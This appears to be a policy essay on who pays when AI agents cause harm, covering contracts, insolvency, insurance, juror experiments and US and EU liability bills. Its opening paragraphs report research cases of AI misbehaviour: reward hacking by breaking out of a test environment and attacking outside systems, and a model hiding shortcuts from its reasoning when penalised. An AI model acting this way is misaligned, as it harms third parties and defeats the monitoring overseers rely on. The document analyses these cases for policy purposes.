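A deployer can limit what a reckless model is able to do, but usually can't make it less reckless. Anthropic traces much of the problem to flawed training tasks that reward cheating or can be solved only by cheating. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems to get a high score. Before this training, the same model did not go nearly as far.

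Anthropic stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026 to look for such flaws, and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks. Earlier in the year, it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. It also found that more training on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning it had seen in Mythos 5. A deployer can't do any of these things, and usually can't see whether the developer has done them. It can buy a different model or, if it is a large enough customer, bargain with the developer.

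One reason for the April pause was that Anthropic had found some runs accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, so that the reasoning affected the model's rewards. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar accident, in which a training run applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

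Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the training look like a great success. Companies make the same mistake when they count how many employees completed a course, and courts made it when they accepted a grievance procedure without asking what happened to the people who used it. In each case, pressure to show signs of good conduct affected those signs more than actual behavior.

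The comparison with companies has limits. A manager who sets up a compliance program for show knows what the law requires and what the program is for. Google's result doesn't require any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earns a better score, and the model scored better when it didn't mention a shortcut. The effect also arises in training, so if a deployer reads its agent's reasoning and blocks a bad act, that doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning unless someone later trains it on the result. Google could also count the shortcuts that the model didn't mention, while regulators and courts rarely see so much of a company's conduct.

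The result matters most for rules that would reward developers for clean records. If developers earned legal credit when their models' reasoning rarely mentioned breaking rules, the easiest way to earn it would be to train on the reasoning so that it mentioned rule-breaking less. Deployers' monitors would then be less able to detect the models' misconduct.

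## How contracts, insolvency, insurance and juries change who pays

The law firm Venable points out in *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* that an AI agent, unlike an employee, cannot share liability with the company that deploys it. A deployer that has to pay for its agent's mistakes can seek reimbursement only from the other companies in the supply chain, above all the developer. If developers agreed to reimburse deployers, holding deployers liable would also give developers a reason to fix the problems that only developers can fix.

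### What developers agree to pay

Suppose the example company has bought its access limits, which leaves a 4 percent yearly chance of a $100 million loss. Better training of the model would cut that chance to 2 percent and cost the developer $1 million a year. It would save the company $2 million a year in expected damages, so both would gain if the company paid the developer between $1 million and $2 million a year for it. But the company can't see how the developer trains its models, so it couldn't check whether the developer had done the training. An indemnity, in which the developer agrees to cover the company's losses, would solve that problem because the developer would then do the training to reduce its own expected losses.

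OpenAI's standard terms for businesses offer much less. They cap a customer's recovery at what it paid OpenAI in the past twelve months, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary on a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas (2026) also quotes a clause under which neither side owes the other indirect or consequential damages, and a passage that makes exceptions for gross negligence, willful misconduct and indemnities. Under that cap, a company that paid $500,000 a year for access to the models and then owed outsiders $100 million could recover half a percent of its loss. It might get even less, because OpenAI could argue that payments to outsiders are consequential damages.

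OpenAI does indemnify companies that build on its models against claims that the output infringes intellectual property, under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. There are exceptions, such as when the customer should have known about the infringement. Anthropic and Google have made similar promises to paying customers since 2023 and 2024. These promises cover an agent that copies a protected text, but not one that deletes a database. Still, they show that developers will take on a customer's risk when enough customers worry about it.

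The rest of the industry seems no more generous. In March 2025, TermScout, a contract analysis company, and Stanford's CodeX center reported that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33 percent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a company the size of PocketOS generally has to accept the standard ones.

Developers can reasonably refuse a broader indemnity because the customer decides what an agent can reach. If Anthropic had promised to cover PocketOS's losses, PocketOS would have had less reason to worry about a powerful token in a file, and Anthropic had no way to know the token was there. A liability cap keeps the loss with the company that controls access. But that company can't retrain the model, so the cap also removes most of the pressure that deployer liability would otherwise put on the developer.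 The remaining pressure is the fear of losing customers, which may matter a good deal after a famous accident but not after one that nobody hears about.

Developers' usage policies also shift some of the risk back to customers. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review, and Anthropic and Google have comparable rules for sensitive uses. Human review may prevent some harm, but these rules can save a developer money even if customers ignore them, because a customer's breach gives the developer a defense when that customer seeks compensation. Under OpenAI's 2023 business terms, a customer whose breach led to a third party's claim also had to indemnify OpenAI.

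Companies can make similar contracts with the people their own systems might harm. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which cover merchants that send it product listings, cap its total liability to a merchant at $1,000, as far as the law permits, and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI. Here OpenAI is both developer and deployer. If its shopping assistant misstated a merchant's prices for a month, a court that enforced the cap would award the merchant no more than $1,000, however strict the liability rule. Legislatures can void such waivers, as some AI bills propose. Without such a law, employer-style liability would mainly protect people who have no contract with the company.

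### Terms of use raised against a user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. ChatGPT was a chatbot here, not an agent, but OpenAI's defense is a prominent example of a company invoking its usage policy against a user.

OpenAI argued that Adam's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to his death (quoted in PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). Its policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and it said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing. He told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very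 way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

A company that writes a rule against using its chatbot for self-harm has foreseen that some people will do so, which makes such use hard to call "unforeseeable". The bus company's card similarly showed that it expected drivers to obstruct other buses. The policy could help OpenAI more in arguing that the victim was partly at fault, because California courts reduce damages by the victim's share of fault. But a jury may be reluctant to blame a teenager in crisis for breaking terms of use, and California law generally lets minors disaffirm their contracts.

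The courts have not yet reached these questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would allow strict product liability claims, or a service, as OpenAI argues. No ruling on the terms-of-use defense had been reported by 1 December.

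Employer-style liability would not remove this defense, because the company could still argue that the victim broke a rule addressed to him and should bear part of the loss. A usage policy that prevents no harm could therefore still help the company when users sue, but not when outsiders do, such as the sawmill in the price-fixing example, which never agreed to the policy.

### Companies that cannot pay

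The example has so far assumed that the company can pay $100 million. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes companies that can't pay for all the harm they might do. Suppose the company has only $10 million in assets. Without access limits, it has a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so it expects to pay $1 million a year. With the limits, it would expect to pay $400,000, plus $2 million for the limits themselves, or $2.4 million in total. The company therefore skips the limits, although they would prevent $6 million of expected harm.

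Under strict liability, the limits are worth buying only if the company has at least about $33 million in assets. Shavell found that a negligence rule can give companies of moderate wealth a somewhat stronger incentive to take care, because a company that takes due care then owes nothing. The table gives expected yearly costs in millions of dollars, assuming that the company pays for the limits out of revenue and that the court can tell whether it should have bought them.

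| Company's assets | Strict liability, no limits | Strict liability, with limits | Negligence, no limits | Negligence, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The company with $25 million buys the limits only under negligence. The company with $10 million doesn't buy them under either rule. It doesn't adopt a written policy either, because that would cost $200,000 and reduce its expected payments by only $10,000. Its lack of money is enough to keep it from taking any precautions. It might still write a policy to satisfy a customer or a regulator, but that would be its only precaution.

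Some measures are worth even less to a company in this position. If backups cut the loss from $100 million to $50 million, the company would gain nothing, because it would lose its $10 million either way. It would therefore undervalue the ability to undo an agent's actions, which is one of the more reliable precautions. It would also use its agent too much. The agent brings the company $5 million a year and costs it $1 million in expected damages, so the company would keep it running while outsiders bear an expected loss of $9 million.

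A small employer's few employees can usually do only limited damage. The harm AI agents can do depends more on what they can access than on the company's headcount or wealth. A three-person company might run agents on the systems of several hundred customers. Employer-style liability would then have the least effect on some of the deployers that could do the most harm relative to their size.

### Moving the risk to a smaller company

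A company with ample assets can also limit its liability by moving its agents into a subsidiary with few assets. In the example, the company buys the limits and expects to pay $6 million a year in all. If it moved its agents into a subsidiary with $10 million in assets and bought no limits, the subsidiary would expect to pay $1 million a year. The group would save $5 million a year, as long as courts respected the legal separation between parent and subsidiary.

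Glynn (2004), in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, explains why courts usually respect the legal separation between a company and its shareholders. State corporation laws limit shareholders' losses to what they invested, even when the shareholder is a parent company in full control. Judges sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, but they do so unpredictably and almost never because of control alone. Lenders can demand higher interest from a risky subsidiary, but accident victims rarely have a chance to bargain with it.

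The furniture maker could also limit its liability without a subsidiary, by hiring a small firm to buy its timber instead of running its own purchasing agent. A company generally isn't liable for the wrongs of its independent contractors, so if the firm's agent fixed prices, the sawmill would have a claim against a business with few assets. To recover from the furniture maker, the sawmill would have to show that the furniture maker was itself careless, perhaps in choosing the contractor, or took part in the price-fixing agreement.

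Several studies have looked for this behavior in industries with large hazards. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared the number of small corporations in different American industries in 1967 and 1980, a period when liability for slow-developing diseases expanded. They used workers' exposure to carcinogens to measure the liability an industry could expect. Hazardous industries gained more small companies than other industries did, and Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20 percent. That effect is surprisingly large, but the industries they compared differed in other ways, and they couldn't observe why anyone had founded a particular company.

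Anna Alberini and David Austin used records of accidental toxic releases to compare states that had adopted strict liability for hazardous waste cleanup with states that kept a negligence standard. In the negligence states, small and large firms had similar spill records after adjustment for output, but in the strict liability states, small firms were associated with more spills. Alberini and Austin suggested that larger firms might have been handing their riskier processes to smaller ones that had less to lose. Alternatively, strict liability may have made large firms more careful and had little effect on small ones, as Shavell's model predicts even if no company restructures.

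The best evidence on parents and subsidiaries comes from the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court case that made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some federal appeals courts had already applied a similar standard, so the ruling gave new protection to parents in only part of the country. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries' toxic emissions in the two parts of the country before and after the ruling. Emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents gained protection. The subsidiaries there seemed to be investing less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, rather than producing more.

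This design is much stronger than a comparison between industries, because the same ruling affected similar plants differently. But the subsidiaries already existed, so Akey and Appel measured how much less companies spend on safety when the law protects the parent, not how many companies would create a subsidiary to get that protection. An increase of 5 to 9 percent suggests that parents still had other reasons to control pollution, such as regulation and their reputations.

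Stricter liability can also give a company a reason to keep risky work in-house, where it can control how carefully people do it. Richard Brooks's *Liability and Organizational Choice* (2002) considers both possibilities for oil shipping. An oil company could charter tankers from small independent owners and leave them liable for spills, or run its own ships and choose the captains. Deployers of AI agents face a similar choice. Software is easier to move to another company than a refinery is, but a bank that hires an obscure contractor to run agents on its customers' accounts still has to explain any accident to those customers.

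Glynn proposes making a company's highest-ranking officers vicariously liable for its wrongs, because every company has at least one person who runs it. In the example, though, an officer with $5 million of personal wealth would only raise the amount at risk from $10 million to $15 million. The access limits would then save the company and its officer $900,000 a year in expected payments, still less than the $2 million they cost. The officer might react more strongly than these averages imply, since few people would accept a 10 percent chance of personal ruin each year. Glynn expects officers to have their companies buy insurance, and thinks their pay gives them enough reason to keep taking sensible risks.

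### Insurance that tests, and insurance that doesn't

If insurers charged only enough to cover expected claims, full cover would cost the example company $10 million a year without access limits and $4 million with them. A company with ample assets might buy it to avoid a sudden loss. The company with $10 million in assets would not, because going without insurance costs it only $1 million a year. Shavell also pointed out in 1986 that the companies least able to pay their victims have the least reason to buy insurance.

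A legislature could require companies that can't afford to pay full damages to buy liability insurance. The effect on safety would depend on whether the insurer can check the limits a company puts on its agent. If it can, the company faces the same costs as a rich company under strict liability, so it either buys the limits or stops using the agent. If the insurer can't check and charges everyone the same, the company gains nothing by buying the limits. Insurance would then compensate victims but remove whatever reason the company had to prevent the harm.

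In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied fuel tanks buried under gas stations. Michigan had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks, and what station owners paid did not depend on the condition of their tanks. When the fund closed in the 1990s, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years. Many owners had closed or replaced old tanks before they failed.

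Judson Boomhower found something similar among Texas oil and gas producers in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). When the state required producers to provide financial security for damage they might leave behind, small producers' environmental records improved and their output fell. Larger producers with better records took over most of that output. The requirement worked partly by making some small companies leave the business. Defenders of a similar rule for AI deployers would have to accept that effect.

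Insurers can easily check a steel tank's age, which predicts leaks fairly well, but they have less information for judging the risk of an AI agent. They have few past claims to study, and a deployer can change an agent's model, tools or instructions in an afternoon, after which the old test results may mean little. Because the law on who is liable for an agent's actions is unsettled, as Eastland reports, an insurer also can't be sure how much of a loss would fall on the company it covers.

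Insurers also worry about many losses happening at once. Car accidents in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer with enough drivers can predict its yearly claims. But thousands of deployers may use the same model, and one fault could affect all of them in the same week. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* quoted an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not a failure by AI agents that caused 10,000 losses at once.

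According to the same article, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley responded by asking American regulators for permission to offer ordinary policies with AI exclusions. WR Berkley's draft excluded claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

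An insurance exclusion gives a large company more reason to prevent losses, because it must pay for them itself. But a small company that loses its cover becomes judgment-proof, meaning it doesn't have the money to pay what a court awards. Its victims may get nothing, and it has less reason to be careful than it would with an insurer that inspected its agents. Its owners may also not know they have lost the cover until they make a claim.

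Other companies have begun to sell insurance specifically for AI. In April 2025, Armilla, a Toronto company, launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy would apply, for example, to a chatbot that gave correct answers 95 percent of the time when Armilla assessed it but later only 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded by a former Anthropic employee, announced in July 2025 that it would write a safety standard for agents, audit them against it and insure those that passed. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, said in early 2026 that it had obtained cover on this basis.

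An insurer's certificate has an advantage over most compliance certificates because its issuer loses money if the agent turns out to be dangerous. That advantage depends on the insurer keeping much of the risk itself, rather than just earning audit fees and passing the risk to others. Armilla's approach of paying only when an agent's performance deteriorates wouldn't cover harm that occurs at the rate found in the assessment. Neither product has been on the market long enough to show whether insured agents cause fewer losses.

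### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Even when a deployer is solvent, a jury may decide that someone else should bear part of the loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide fault when a machine may be among those to blame. The study recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss.

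One case resembles the PocketOS deletion. The owners of an electronics store and a neighboring restaurant shared a server. The restaurant owner gave an AI system the password and asked it to fix his slow website, without telling it that the server also held the store's data. The server was full, so the system deleted old files without asking. Most belonged to the store, which had ignored two emails recommending a free backup. The store owner sued the restaurant owner and Z Inc., which had developed and deployed the system.

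The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user (here the restaurant owner), Z Inc. and the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69, or 36 percent, had assigned the AI system some fault at least once. Jurors did so in 37 percent of answers about the deleted data, but in only 10 percent of answers about a diet plan that had done no harm by itself.

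In a case about a leaked book manuscript, three jurors began with the same division: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. Their second answers were quite different. In the last two columns, each defendant is assumed to pay only its own share.

| | Victim's share | Company's share | User's share | Victim can recover | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
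| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first juror assigned all of the AI system's share of the blame to the company. The second divided that share roughly in proportion to the blame each party already had. The third shifted more blame than that to the victim and the user, leaving the company with less than it had before.

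Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73 percent) moved some of the system's share to the victim, the user or both. These include answers like the second juror's, which divided that share in proportion, as American courts often do when a defendant is insolvent. The figure was 27 percent by a stricter measure, which counts only answers that gave the victim or user more than a proportional share. In 23 of the 97 answers, the additional blame went only to the victim, whose compensation would fall as a result.

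Every juror received the same new information, so no comparison group answered twice without it. Some of the change in answers may have come from jurors reconsidering rather than from the information. The jurors all had university degrees, worked alone and did not hear lawyers argue. A real jury would deliberate, and the victim's lawyer would tell it that Z Inc. should be held responsible for its own software.

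Employers cannot benefit from this kind of shift when an employee is at fault. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportioning liability, an employer that is vicariously liable owes the employee's entire share of the fault as well as its own. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64 percent. In Pennsylvania, a victim can collect the full damages from one defendant if that defendant's share is above 60 percent.

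The same rule would work for AI agents if the verdict form had a line for the agent's conduct. If jurors put 15 percent there, the judge would add it to the deployer's share without asking them to divide it again. All three jurors in the table would then have produced the first juror's result. Merely telling jurors to treat the agent's acts as the deployer's own would be less reliable, because they would still choose the final percentages. Automatic attribution can't help a victim whom the jury blamed heavily from the start. In the case of the deleted data, jurors gave the store owner an average of 41 percent of the fault once the AI system was excluded.

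The law would also have to define who counts as the deployer. The restaurant owner gave the agent its task and its access, as PocketOS did, so employer-style liability might add the AI system's share to his rather than to Z Inc.'s. The store owner could then legally claim that share from him, but a restaurant may not have $100,000.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that if both the company and the user were careless, the victim should be able to collect the full damages from either. That would help when a restaurant is too poor to pay, but not when blame has shifted to the victim, and the victim would still have to prove that the company was careless. Jurors who knew about such a rule might also invent a little fault for the richest defendant. In a final round, Nguyen and colleagues explained this and similar rules to some of the jurors and showed them how their percentages would change the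 payments. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of such a threshold.

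## How current AI liability laws and bills treat written policies

A legislature could make deployers liable by statute for their agents' share of the blame. American legislators have proposed many AI liability rules since 2025, but most apply to developers, and those that apply to deployers usually require some fault. The rules differ on four points that affect what companies do: who pays, whether the victim must prove fault, whether a written policy or safety program helps the defendant, and whether companies gain anything by monitoring and reporting.

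### California, Colorado and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so it covers deployers as well as developers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before their vote, found no defendant who had won with that argument.

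TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would use it to exclude all evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The enacted text expressly allows these three kinds of evidence. A victim must still prove an ordinary claim, usually negligence, and a deployer can still offer its written rules as evidence of care.

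Colorado's new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about consumers, such as hiring and lending. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. It replaces a 2024 act under which a deployer that met the act's requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objects that the new law drops both the duty of care and the requirement that deployers have risk management programs.

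Colorado's new law does not give victims a new right to sue. It divides fault between developers and deployers when someone sues for discrimination under existing law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible, before taking it to court. This encourages companies to correct violations the state finds but gives them little reason to look for violations before then.

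In Colorado, a developer's liability depends partly on its own documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended and the system materially contributed to the violation. If a developer's documentation limits a screening tool to warehouse jobs and a hospital uses it to reject nurses, only the hospital would be liable for the discrimination. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that marketing counts too, so the developer couldn't avoid liability by writing narrow documentation while advertising the tool for every job.

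Complying with the Colorado law is not a defense under other laws. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to adopt governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. Companies may therefore keep producing much of the paperwork that the legislature no longer requires.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A deployer generally pays only in special cases, such as when it substantially modifies the system outside the manufacturer's control. Courts consider a product's instructions when they decide whether it is defective, so a clear warning may help the manufacturer a little. However, a contract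 term can't remove the manufacturer's liability to victims.

Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. This discourages companies from hiding their logs but gives them little reason to keep logs in the first place. The directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped the rental businesses that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion.

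The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove against companies that build or use AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. European deployers therefore remain subject to each country's rules on negligence and employers' liability.

### The AI LEAD Act and similar proposals

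The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI nationwide. A victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had "exercised all possible care".

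A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, it could be liable only in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the developer is in court and can pay, the court must, on request, dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system.

The stand-in rule is the closest the bill comes to employer-style liability. If an American company used an open model from a Chinese developer that American courts can't reach, and a defect in the model hurt someone, the company could owe whatever the developer would have owed, even if it had used the model carefully. It could seek reimbursement from the developer but probably wouldn't get it. The rule would therefore give companies a good reason to prefer suppliers that can be sued.

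Under this bill too, the developer's documents affect who pays. Using a system as its developer intended is never misuse, so a developer that stated the intended uses narrowly would make it easier to accuse deployers of misuse. But the developer would remain liable for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen. A deployer's own instructions would matter less. A rule against deleting data might help show that the deployer had not intentionally misused its agent, but few victims could prove intentional misuse even without such a rule.

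The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability under it. That could weaken the liability caps in developers' standard contracts. Under the bill, though, deployers would seldom have to pay for their agents' wrongs, so they would gain less from this change.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released on 18 March 2026, has similar rules for deployers and contracts. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), developers of advanced AI could also be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations, and providers of high-risk systems would need annual audits for political bias and annual ethics training for their staff. The evaluations could reveal dangerous behavior because outsiders would test the models themselves,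 but a company could satisfy the training requirement without changing its agents.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model state bill that would also treat the most powerful models as products. The institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) describes deployers as potentially liable alongside the developer, with each company's share depending on how much it contributed to the harm. Courts would look at a model's safety protocols, testing and human controls to decide whether it was defective. A safety program could therefore help the developer, and courts would again have to distinguish good programs from ones that exist only on paper.

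### Strict liability for developers

Two proposals would go further and make developers pay without proof of carelessness. Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A developer would be liable even if it took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc, so a safety policy would benefit the developer only by preventing harm.

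This partly resembles employer-style liability, with the developer in the employer's place. It suits harm that better training could prevent. In the PocketOS case, however, it would put the cost on companies that had not chosen the token.

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), limits strict liability to disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers only very capable general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempts deployers and voids any contract that forces anyone else to cover a developer's liability.

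The Institute argues for exempting deployers mainly because they have little ability to test or fix the underlying model and because developers use contracts to push liability onto them. It defends strict liability by arguing that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. These reasons are strong for a disaster such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but weaker for everyday accidents, which deployers can often prevent by limiting access.

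Gabriel Weil makes a broader case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If nobody yet knows how to make an advanced system safe, a developer subject only to negligence law can take every known precaution, cause great harm and owe nothing. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for better precautions, or to wait.

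Ordinary damages would still be too low for the worst risks, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, and require developers to carry insurance. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which would be difficult. Higher damages would also discourage disclosure unless hiding an incident cost even more.

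### Liability for hacking

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). "Operator" here means roughly what "deployer" means elsewhere.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US Senate bill with different liability standards for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI was both operator and developer when its models attacked Hugging Face. A prosecutor would probably find the developer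 standard easier to meet, because it doesn't require proof that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack.

The operator standard could discourage testing. A deployer that found its agent breaking into systems in 5 percent of tests would know about the danger, while one that ran no tests could honestly deny knowing. Either could point to an instruction that forbade hacking. A "should have known" standard for operators would reduce the incentive to avoid testing, but courts would have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

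### Immunity, records and no-fault compensation

According to the text on Congress.wiki, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill, the RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify for this safe harbor, the developer would have to publish and maintain documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly.

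Suppose an AI system misses a tumor on a scan, and its developer had publicly disclosed that the system often misses tumors of that kind. The developer would be immune, so the patient would have to sue the doctor and prove malpractice. If the doctor had been reasonably careful, the patient might recover nothing. Publishing the weakness would help doctors avoid some of these errors, and the developer could look for weaknesses without fear that its findings would be used against it. But the developer would have the same immunity whether the system missed 1 percent of tumors or 10 percent, so the law would give it no reason to fix the problem.

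Senator Mark Warner's draft bill would require companies that provide AI agents to act prudently, keep real-time records that users could review, and get a user's specific consent before handing authority to another agent (FindKnowDo, *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*). Contracts could not waive providers' basic duties to users. The record-keeping rule would address part of the monitoring problem, but it is designed for users, not for outsiders whom an agent might harm. A companion bill would set up voluntary incident reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

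*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel's report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares liability, immunity and no-fault compensation as approaches to AI harm. These approaches could affect the example company's precautions differently.

Under strict liability, the company pays for access limits. It skips them if it can get immunity by publishing a cheap document, just as it does when a written prohibition is a complete defense. If immunity requires the limits, the company pays for them, but only because the legislature has correctly identified the best precaution and keeps the law up to date.

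A no-fault fund would pay victims without a lawsuit, even if the company responsible were bankrupt. Its effect on safety would depend on how it raised the money. If every deployer paid the same fee, a company would save nothing by buying limits on its agents. Michigan's public fund similarly gave gas stations little reason to replace their old tanks. Fees based on the losses each company caused could restore the incentive, but the fund would then need to trace the harm to the right company.

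### Why the proposals aim at developers

The table compares the main rules with employer-style liability. None of the federal proposals is law, and any introduced bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

| Rule | Who pays | Must the victim prove fault? | Does a policy or safety program help? | Are monitoring and reporting rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
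| California AB 316 (in force) | Developer, deployer or user, under existing law | Usually | Yes, as evidence of care | No |
| Colorado law (January 2027) | Each company for its part in discrimination | Depends on the claim | The developer's stated uses can protect it | Companies can correct violations before a state lawsuit |
| EU product directive (December 2026) | Mainly the manufacturer | No, but must show a defect | Instructions may help a little | No, but refusing to disclose evidence is penalized |
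| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Mainly the developer | Not if the product was defective | Warnings and stated uses can help | No |
| Blackburn's draft | Mainly the developer | Not for some claims | Limits on contract waivers | Federal evaluations and audits are compulsory |
| Future of Life Institute, product bill | Mainly the developer | Depends on state product law | Yes, in judging whether the model was defective | None announced |
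| Future of Life Institute, catastrophe bill | Developer | No | No | None announced |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developer | No | No | None announced |
| Hawley-Murphy proposal | Developer and operator | Yes | Reasonable safeguards protect developers | None announced |
| RISE Act (bill) | The professional, if careless | Yes | Published documentation gives the developer immunity | Disclosing known failures is a condition of immunity |
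| Employer-style liability | Deployer | Only that the agent's act was a wrong | No | No |

None of these proposals would make deployers generally liable for their agents' wrongs when the deployers themselves are not at fault. Nor does any of them follow Arlen and Kraakman's recommendation to combine strict liability with a heavier penalty for failing to monitor.

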